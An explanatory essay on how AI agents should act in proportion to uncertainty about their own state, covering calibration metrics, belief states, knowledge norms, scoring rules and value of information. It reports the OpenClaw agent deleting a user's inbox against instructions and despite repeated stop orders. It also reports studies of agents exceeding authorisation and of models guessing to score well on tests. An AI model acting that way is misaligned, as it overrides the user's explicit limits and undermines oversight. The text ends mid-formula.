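# Calibrated behaviour in AI agents: acting in proportion to uncertainty about one's own state

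## Confidence, calibration and what an agent may not know about itself

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes a task. Its behaviour is calibrated if it acts as boldly or cautiously as its evidence warrants. It goes ahead when the evidence is good, checks or asks when the evidence is weak, and takes more care when mistakes would be more serious. The term comes from forecasting, where a weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 80% of the days that had an 80% forecast. Much of what an agent has to be unsure about is its own state, including whether its notes are accurate, whether its last command worked, whether it has permission to act and whether it is capable of the task.

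Acting in proportion to one's doubts is different from being right. An agent that deletes the only copy of a folder on a hunch has acted recklessly, even if it guessed correctly that nobody needed the folder.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had deleted her email against instructions. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started trashing mail in bulk. Her screenshots show that she ordered it to stop three times in about two minutes while the commands kept running. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed the processes.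 Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* includes the agent's own count, which was hundreds of messages.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the surrounding software usually has a model summarize the history, then discards the history and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that information left out of the summary no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and according to Yue, the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

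The agent's later reply complicates that account. When Yue asked whether it remembered the order not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This suggests that the agent still had the rule when it broke it, but Yue's question had just restated the rule, so an agent whose summary had dropped it could have given the same reply. The orders to stop are stronger evidence against the account, because compaction can remove old instructions and these were new. Unless they failed to reach the model while it was working, lost memory cannot fully explain what the agent did.

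Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restaged the episode as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a mailbox, tools to list, read and delete messages, and a similar instruction to suggest deletions but do nothing until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they compacted it into a summary and sent a prompt such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it did afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary left it out (37%).

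So compaction can produce this failure, and Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. When the researchers restated the rule immediately after compaction, 13% of sessions still ended in unauthorised deletions. One reason may be that a summary can also change how the task is described. In one session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, a request for suggestions had become an instruction to delete promotional mail.

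Stronger models also lose rules when their context is summarised. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had frontier models rebuild software from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary, and about two by the tenth. The agents kept their progress because it was in files they could reread, but the rules existed only in the context. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

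### Five kinds of uncertainty about oneself

The inbox case is partly a problem of memory. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents states that an agent must decide what to do from only what it remembers and what it observes. A summary that omits a rule looks exactly like the summary of a session that never had the rule, so the agent can't tell from the summary that anything is missing.

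An agent can also be unsure what its past actions did. A command may fail silently, or do only half its work and still report success. An agent that has sent twenty deletion commands in a loop may not know how many messages it has deleted.

An agent may remember all its instructions and still not know whether they permit the next step. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on tasks that offered both an authorised and an unauthorised route. The agents overstepped their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 trajectories (a trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's observations and actions on one task). The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it did not. One would expect this gap if some of the overstepping came from doubts that a question could have settled, but it does not prove that asking prevents overstepping,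 because the agents that asked may have been more careful in other ways.

An agent may also be wrong about its ability. Yue admitted to growing overconfident because the workflow had handled the test inbox for weeks. An agent judging its competence from that record would have made the same error, because the record covered only an inbox too small to trigger compaction. The agent may be wrong about its situation too, such as whether it is working in a test account or a live one. A command that is harmless in a test account can do damage in a live one.

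These uncertainties increase one another. An agent that has lost an instruction will misjudge what it is permitted to do, and one that does not know whether its last command worked cannot judge its own ability well.

### What can be found out and what cannot

Some doubts yield to a question or a look at a file, and others do not yield to anything. The usual technical terms are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more information can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the task itself. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, give the standard way to separate them, using entropy, a measure of how unsettled a question is. For a yes-or-no question entropy runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty):

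total entropy = average entropy that would remain if one knew which hypothesis was true + information that the outcome and the hypothesis share

Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds, and nobody has looked at it. Each has a 50% chance of landing heads and a total entropy of 1 bit. The fair coin's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, so inspecting the coin can't reduce it, whereas the trick coin's is entirely epistemic, so looking at either side removes it. An agent that has only the 50% figure can't tell whether checking would help, which is what it most needs to know before acting.

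Epistemic uncertainty is hard to separate from noise in a language model. The separation requires a range of hypotheses, and a deployed model is a single set of learned parameters. Treating that model as the only hypothesis makes the epistemic term zero, so ignorance is counted as noise.

The boundary also shifts once the system can act. An unreliable tool returns noisy readings, but the agent can query it again. Lin and colleagues list an underspecified request under aleatoric uncertainty, but their remedy is to ask the user. For an agent, it is more useful to distinguish what some available step would reveal from what no step would. The agent could have found out whether Yue had approved the deletions by sending one message, but nobody, including Yue, could know whether Yue would want a particular email back in three years.

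### Scoring confidence

Researchers measure an agent's calibration by comparing its confidence, expressed as a number, with what turned out to be true. They can ask the model for this number, which gives its stated confidence, or derive it from the model's output probabilities, repeated samples or internal activations, which gives its internal confidence.

An agent's confidence estimates are calibrated if a fraction p of the claims it holds with confidence p are correct. Of ten claims held at 80% confidence, about eight should be true, so a calibrated agent can be wrong about two of them without being at fault.

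Suppose an agent makes ten claims of the form "this step worked". It is 90% confident in five, of which four are true, and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are true. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), claims are grouped into bins by confidence. The ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of claims in each. Here the gaps are 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the ECE is 0.15. The agent is overconfident in both bins, and overall its average confidence is 75% while only 60% of its claims are true. The choice of bins affects the ECE, sometimes enough to change which of two methods looks better.

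The Brier score doesn't require bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A true claim held at 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a false one contributes 0.81. At 60%, a true claim contributes 0.16 and a false one 0.36. The contributions of the ten claims add up to 2.25, so the average, which is the Brier score, is 0.225.

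AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim had higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The example has six true claims and four false ones, which makes 24 pairs. The true claim has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

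By comparison, a forecaster who knows only that 60% of such claims are true might answer "60%" every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten claims are true, but nobody could use the answers to decide which step to recheck.

| Confidence given to the ten claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent: 90% for five, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
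| The base rate: 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| The agent, corrected: 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The overconfident agent has the worst ECE of the three, but its Brier score is better than the base-rate forecaster's because the Brier score also measures how well an agent separates easy cases from hard ones. In the last row, recalibration lowers the agent's confidence scores to match its record without changing their order, so AUROC stays the same. Recalibration therefore doesn't help an agent with poor discrimination spot its own failures. Experiments are needed to find out how real agents score on these measures.

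All of this concerns single claims, but an agent's task is a chain of steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, warned that a system with 95% accuracy per step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all twenty work is 36%. If they don't, an agent can't work out its reliability over the whole task from the reliability of each step alone, as an example from Lin and colleagues shows. An agent takes two steps whose success depends on one toss of a fair coin, and it gives each step a 50% chance of success. Each estimate is perfectly calibrated, and their product is 25%. But the true chance of completing the task is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

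### Belief states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presents the classical theory of how to act without knowing what state one is in. It starts with a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but sometimes it tries to move and stays where it is, and sometimes a corridor looks like a corner. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes such a problem by listing the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation after each action. The agent never sees the state directly, so it uses its observations and past actions to maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in.

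A simple example of theirs has four squares in a row, with a goal on square 3. The other three squares look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4, moves east, and does not see the goal.

| Square | Belief before | After moving east | After not seeing the goal |
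|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The third column spreads the old beliefs along the possible moves. The agent can be on square 2, for example, only if it started on square 1 and the move worked, which has probability 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3. It is on square 1 if it started there or on square 2 and the move went wrong, which gives 0.333 × 0.1 twice over, or 0.067. The observation then rules out square 3, and dividing what is left by its total, 0.667, makes the beliefs add up to 1 again. In symbols, for an old belief b, an action a and an observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

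b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where T gives the chance of each move and O the chance of each observation. A second move east, again with no goal in sight, puts 0.736 on square 4. Some belief always stays on the other squares, since either move may have failed.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that carrying forward only the most probable state, though simpler, is not sufficient in general. An agent that is lost may do best to stop and read a map, and it can only work that out if it keeps track of how lost it is. In their best-known example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time. If the agent starts out thinking both doors equally likely, hearing one growl on the left raises its belief that the tiger is there to 85%, and a second raises it to 97%. The optimal plan is to keep listening until one side leads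 by two growls, or by five if listening is right only 65% of the time.

A correctly computed belief state also contains everything in the agent's history that bears on where it is now, so the agent can discard the history. A compacted summary is supposed to do the same job, but with much weaker guarantees. The theory assumes that someone has supplied the right probabilities for every move and observation, and nobody has these for a language model working through an inbox. An ordinary summary also doesn't attach a probability to each line, and it tends to record the most likely state of affairs as a fact.

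### A backup that may not exist

In a hypothetical case, an agent has been tidying a disk for hours and its history has been compacted. Its notes contain the line "backup completed". Its next task is to delete the original files. It can delete them immediately, leave them alone, or first check whether the backup exists.

| Action | If the backup exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the originals | +1 | −50 |
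| Leave the files alone | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | costs 0.5, before any gain from deleting | costs 0.5 |

The best choice depends on how likely it is that the backup exists, and the note doesn't include a probability. The notes would contain the same two-word summary whether the agent had copied the files and compared them with the originals or had only issued the copy command and seen no error.

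## Being right as the standard

The simplest way to judge this agent is to look at the disk afterwards. The agent was right to delete the originals if the backup exists, and wrong otherwise. On this view, it doesn't matter what the agent believed at the time or how good its reasons were.

There is a good case for judging agents by whether they are right. A user who asks an agent to tidy a disk gains little if the agent fails, even if it accurately predicted that it would. Calibration doesn't even require skill, since a forecaster can achieve it by always answering "60%" about events that happen 60% of the time. Most users would prefer an overconfident agent that completes 95% of its tasks to a perfectly calibrated one that completes 40%.

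A cautious model also withholds correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong. Its confidence was well calibrated but only fair at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining the questions it was least sure of, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or 390 per 1,000 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%.

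Yona and colleagues also argue that most progress on factual accuracy has come from expanding models' knowledge, and little from improving their ability to detect gaps in it. Someone who cares only about correctness could conclude that developers should make models more capable and let their uncertainty shrink as a result.

More capable models will still face some uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Models also get some easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4%. Ability helps even less with uncertainty about an agent's own state. For example, a more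 capable model still can't tell from the note "backup completed" whether the backup is sound.

The 52% figure also applies to a model that can only answer or say nothing. An agent can often check instead, and in the backup case it loses half a point by checking.

### Acting only on what one knows

In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley defend a stricter version of the correctness view: one should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if one knows it. They argue against the standard theory of rational choice, in which people should maximise expected utility given their degrees of belief, and knowledge plays no part.

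They start from the way people criticise one another. If Hannah leads a friend down the wrong street on a hunch about where the restaurant is, the friend can complain that Hannah didn't know it was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, even if the needle turns out to be fine.

Hawthorne and Stanley's best example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for their ticket. The holder reasons that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will get them nothing, so they should take the cent. This is absurd, even though the first premise is 99.99% likely to be true. Hawthorne and Stanley argue that the reasoning is bad because the holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

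Expected utility explains the mistake equally well, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. So a more telling case is one where the holder should sell, such as when a buyer offers five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two dollars. Even then, "I will lose" is a bad reason for selling. The knowledge norm explains what is wrong with that reasoning, whereas comparing the value of selling and keeping the ticket does not.

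In its full form, the norm covers choices where the best option depends on whether the proposition is true, as it does with the backup. Hawthorne and Stanley hold that in these cases it is appropriate to treat the proposition as a reason if and only if one knows it.

Nobody can know something false, so an agent that inspects the backup carefully, gets a misleading result and deletes the originals has violated the norm, however good its evidence was. Hawthorne and Stanley accept this and say that such an agent has an excuse. The excuse is much weaker for an agent that knows it doesn't know. For example, an agent that is aware its notes are unchecked summaries could hardly claim that it mistook them for knowledge.

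One objection is that people often act sensibly on partial beliefs. A driver at a fork who thinks the restaurant is probably on the left, and can't check, should go left. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that the driver can act on a known probability, or on the facts behind it, such as that three out of five passers-by pointed left. Likewise, the agent can reason from "my notes contain the words 'backup completed'", which it knows, but not from "the backup exists".

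This answer saves the norm by making it a rule about premises. Expected utility then determines what to do given those premises. Hawthorne and Stanley allow this, though they want the probabilities to come from what the agent knows. *Two Ways to Put Knowledge First* defends the norm but drops that condition on the probabilities, arguing that an agent's knowledge can't explain why acting on a partial belief is rational.

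### The surgeon and the timetable

The philosopher Jessica Brown (2008) argues in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* that acting sometimes requires less than knowledge and sometimes more.

To show that it can be more, she describes a woman who checks a railway website, sees a 12.20 express and stays at work until noon because of it. A hacker has replaced the timetables with last season's, but the current timetable happens to include a 12.20 express too. Her belief is therefore true, and it is well supported. Most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge, because it is true only by coincidence. But the woman seems to have reasoned perfectly well, and her partner would have no grounds for complaint on learning about the hacker. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, also argues that one may treat something as a reason without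 knowing it.

Brown uses a surgeon to illustrate the opposite problem. In the morning, a student watches the surgeon examine a patient and decide to remove the diseased left kidney. In the afternoon, with the patient anaesthetised on the table, the surgeon is reading the notes. The student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate before checking the records, given what it would mean to take out the wrong one.

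If the nurse is right, knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it. An agent that verified a backup yesterday would still need to check it again, which takes only a moment, before deleting irreplaceable files today.

Hawthorne and Stanley have two possible replies. The first is that high stakes destroy knowledge, so the surgeon knew in the clinic which kidney it was but no longer knows in the operating theatre. Brown finds this implausible, and it can't explain why people should refuse bets with small stakes and terrible odds. Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet that pays a million-millionth of a penny if she was and costs her £3 if she wasn't.

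Another possible reply is that a surgeon who cuts without checking is reasoning correctly on this occasion but shows a bad habit that will cause a disaster on some other day. Brown answers that these two claims conflict. If mistakes are likely enough to make the habit bad, they may also be likely enough to undermine the surgeon's claim to know.

The point about habits matters more for software than for a surgeon, because a developer who releases one model into many sessions is choosing a habit for all of them. If one note in a thousand is wrong, an agent that acts on its notes without checking them will destroy about 100 sets of files over 100,000 sessions. That is a reason to make it check, whether or not philosophers would say it "knew" its notes were right in the other 99,900.

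### Good conduct and good luck

Conduct and outcome can come apart in either direction. The table applies the points from the backup example to four cases.

| Case | What the agent does | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, good outcome | Checks, finds the backup and deletes the originals | The copies are sound | +0.5 |
| Proportionate, bad outcome | Checks, finds what looks like a complete backup and deletes the originals | A storage fault had hidden the fact that the copies were unusable | −50.5 |
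| Reckless, good outcome | Deletes the originals because of the two-word note | The backup happens to exist | +1 |
| Reckless, bad outcome | Deletes the originals because of the two-word note | There is no backup | −50 |

The lucky reckless agent gets the highest score and the unlucky careful agent gets the lowest. Given the same outcome, the reckless agent scores half a point more because it avoids the deduction for checking. Checking makes the bad outcome rarer, but a single outcome can't show that benefit.

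The knowledge norm does better here than judging by results alone. The reckless agent violates it even when the backup exists, because a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The norm differs from the proportionate standard only in the case of the careful agent with the unusable copies. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that this agent broke a rule but has an excuse, whereas under the proportionate standard it did nothing wrong.

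A developer who reviews agents only by their results would try to correct the careful agent and leave the lucky one alone. The storage fault needs fixing, but the careful agent's behaviour doesn't.

### The drug that is certainly not the best

Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) gives an example in which a careful agent should not aim to do what is actually best. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which.

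Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that either B or C is better. If her aim were to be right, in the sense of choosing the best drug, she would have to gamble on B or C.

Checking the backup has the same structure. Even a reliable check is never the best choice in hindsight, because deleting the files immediately does better if the backup exists and leaving them alone does better if it doesn't. The agent can work this out in advance, so an agent that aimed only to pick the action that turns out best would never make a check that took time or effort.

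The philosopher Fred Feldman rejects Jackson's conclusion. Discussing a case of the same form, he insists that the doctor ought to give whichever drug would in fact be best, as Mason (2013) notes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Mason disagrees with Feldman but concedes that the example isn't an argument by itself. People use "right" in more than one sense. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may naturally say that prescribing B would have been right, while her patient can still say that she did the right thing.

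Feldman's sense of the word is useful for learning from a case afterwards, but it doesn't help Jill, who has to choose before she knows. For choices like hers, Mason defends a standard that depends on what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances. She rejects a standard that takes the agent's actual beliefs as given, since those could be crazy. If an agent deleted the files because it was absolutely certain of its two-word note, it would be acting in line with its own beliefs but would still be reckless.

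### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers mostly grade language models by correctness alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence.

On a typical test, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

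p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and its expected score from "I don't know" is 0. So it should answer whenever p is above zero. If a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and on such a test naming one is better than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets 4 of them right. If only correct answers count, the second model scores 64 to the first's 60, and its 36 wrong answers aren't penalized.

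Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a guess made with confidence t breaks even on average.

| Stated target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence | Expected score from answering at 80% confidence |
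|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a target of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper says 2, but its formula gives 3). The model that knows 60 answers and abstains on the rest keeps its 60 points. The guesser gets 64 right and 36 wrong, so it scores 64 − 108 = −44.

Many earlier tests penalised errors, but the proposal is new in telling the model what the penalty is and adding it to the tests that developers already compete on. Telling the model the penalty allows one model to be best at every setting, by answering freely when the penalty is low and holding back when it is high, whereas under a hidden penalty a cautious model and a bold one can each be best for some purposes. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It is close to proportionate action,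 but applies only to answering questions.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in Nature, gives a real example of the problem. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the questions stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini came out ahead.

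They also tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models of the time. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would have dropped it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

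This establishes that ordinary grading favours guessing, but not how much less models would guess if the grading changed, because nobody in the experiment trained a model under the new rule. Yona and colleagues put more of the blame on models' poor ability to tell their errors from their correct answers. Better incentives will make a model without that ability withhold both. The two explanations are compatible, and the SimpleQA results give some support to each.

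### Whether the tests have changed

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, runs tests on a model's repairs to real software. An agent that submits a broken repair gets the same zero as one that reports it couldn't find the fault. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still place an admission of ignorance below a passable answer containing falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the same benchmarks as all-or-nothing and adds that human raters, whose preferences help to train models, often favour confident answers over hedged ones.

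The April 2026 Nature paper found that the vast majority of popular evaluations still worked this way. No major benchmark appears to have added a stated confidence target by late 2026.

New tests of confidence have appeared alongside the old ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) requires a probability with each multiple-choice answer and uses the Brier score. It treats a refusal as a random guess held at 25% confidence, so a model can't improve its score by skipping hard questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate next to accuracy in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the benchmark's November version put Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon at 4.2%, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

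Developers who look at these tests can now distinguish a model that abstains from one that guesses. But Kalai and colleagues warned about this arrangement in 2025, arguing that a few extra hallucination tests would be outweighed by the many tests that reward guessing.

### What correctness is still needed for

The truth still matters even if these replies are correct, because nobody can score an agent's confidence without finding out which of its claims were true. An agent also needs ability as well as good judgment about its limits. If it correctly doubts that it can do anything, and so asks its user about every step, it is acting in proportion to its uncertainty but is of little use.

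Results also become good evidence about conduct once there are enough of them. Suppose one in twenty notes that read "backup completed" is wrong, and an agent meets 10,000 of them. If it always deletes immediately, it gains 9,500 points from the correct notes and loses 25,000 on the wrong ones, a total of −15,500. If it always checks first, and the checks are reliable, it gains 4,750 and loses 250, a total of 4,500. The agent that never checks is right 95% of the time and still does far worse, so even someone who cares only about results has to consider how much harm each error does as well as how many errors there are.

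## Expected value as the standard

For a single note at the same 95% reliability, the same arithmetic gives an average of −1.55 points for deleting immediately and 0.45 for checking first. Many economists, statisticians and engineers would say that these figures are enough to show that the agent should check first. On their view, the right action is the one with the highest expected value, given the agent's probabilities and the value of each outcome. Acting proportionately just means maximising expected value, so caution has no separate role. The view also explains why Jill was right to prescribe drug A, because a near-certain partial cure is worth more on average than an even chance of a full cure or death.

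The main argument for the view is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage set out seven conditions that a rational person's preferences among actions should satisfy. One rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Another is that someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow for a prize of £10 should still choose rain for a prize of £1,000, because the size of the prize doesn't affect the weather. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven chooses as if they had given each state of the world a probability and each outcome a number, called a utility, and picked the action with the highest average utility. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) applied the theorem to artificial agents by treating each possible way of responding to inputs as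 one of Savage's actions.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose an agent can answer a question or abstain. A correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If the agent is right with probability p, the expected value of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is at least zero when p(1 + L) ≥ L, so the agent should answer when

p ≥ L/(1 + L)

In other words, the odds of being right have to be at least L to 1.

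| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold | Expected score at 80% confidence | At 95% | At 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −1.20 | 0.45 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −19.20 | −4.05 | 0.495 |

The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed use this formula in reverse, starting from the threshold and working out the penalty.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the rule in papers of 1957 and 1970 on pattern recognition, a field that includes machine reading of printed characters. Chow let the machine reject an input instead of guessing, which engineers now call the reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the best strategy is to reject whenever the expected cost of guessing exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the machine should reject when 1 − p is greater than d,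 and setting d to 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above. In practice, according to *Learning with Rejection*, the cost of a rejection may be that of another medical test or of passing a caller to a human.

An agent on the wrong side of the threshold loses, on average, (1 + L) times the distance between its confidence and the threshold. With L = 100, answering at 98% confidence loses about 1 point, while answering at 80% loses about 19. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test language models and found that they mostly kept answering when they should have abstained.

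### Paying to find out

The threshold rule assumes that the agent can't learn anything before it chooses. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard worked out the value of learning something first. His example was a company that is bidding for a contract and might pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. The value of information is the expected value of choosing with it minus the expected value of choosing without it, and this is the most that anyone should pay for it.

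Howard's method solves the backup example. Let p be the agent's probability that the backup exists, and suppose that a check always reveals the truth. The expected values are

delete: p − 50(1 − p) = 51p − 50

leave: 0

check: p − 0.5

The last line holds because the agent loses half a point for checking and then gains a point if it finds the backup. Checking is better than leaving the files alone when p is above 0.5, and better than deleting them immediately when p − 0.5 > 51p − 50, which means p is below 0.99. So the agent should leave the files alone below 0.5, check between 0.5 and 0.99, and delete without checking above 0.99. If it couldn't check, it should delete when p is above 50/51, or about 0.98.

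| Probability that the backup exists | Delete | Leave | Check | Best action | Value of the information, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −34.7 | 0 | −0.2 | Leave | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | −19.4 | 0 | 0.1 | Check | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | −4.1 | 0 | 0.4 | Check | 0.90 |
| 0.985 | 0.235 | 0 | 0.485 | Check | 0.75 |
| 0.995 | 0.745 | 0 | 0.495 | Delete | 0.25 |

An agent that would otherwise delete should skip the check only when p is above the upper limit, where the expected loss the check would prevent, (1 − p) × 50, is less than the half point lost by checking. If the files were worth ten times as much, the limit would rise to 0.999.

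Checking is worth most at p = 50/51, where deleting and leaving are equally good. The agent is most uncertain at p = 0.5, where entropy is 1 bit. At 50/51 entropy is 0.14 bits, yet the check is worth almost twice as much as at 0.5. An agent that checked whenever its entropy was high would often check at the wrong times, because the value of checking depends on whether the result could change what the agent does.

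Real checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the check always passes a good backup but passes a missing one 10% of the time, and the agent can run it only once. Checking then has an expected value of p − 5(1 − p) − 0.5 and is the best choice only when p is between about 0.92 and 0.99. An agent that is 60% sure the backup is good should now leave the files alone instead of checking.

The value of information can also separate bad conduct from ignorance. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compare an agent's action with the best action in each state it might be in, and split the expected shortfall into two parts:

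expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

The belief-action gap is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a backup exists, cannot check, and deletes the files. Its expected regret is 0.1 × 50 = 5 points. Leaving the files alone would have been 4.1 points better in expectation, so the belief-action gap is 4.1 points. The other 0.9 points come from not knowing whether the backup exists. On the expected-value view, only the gap counts against the agent's conduct.

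### When the response should be a matter of degree

When an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the expected value of each action is a straight line in the probability p, so the best action changes only where two lines cross. The agent should therefore do the same thing at 55% as at 98%, then stop checking at 99%.

A graded response makes sense when the agent can choose an amount and each further unit gains less or risks more than the one before. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) gives the best-known example. A gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking even-money bets, but each message is right only with probability q. Staking everything on every game gives the highest expected capital. With q = 0.6, the expected capital after ten bets is about 6.2 times the starting capital. But the gambler has a 99.4%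 chance of being broke by then, and is certain to go broke eventually if he keeps staking everything.

Kelly maximised the long-run growth rate of the capital instead. Staking a fraction f of the capital multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

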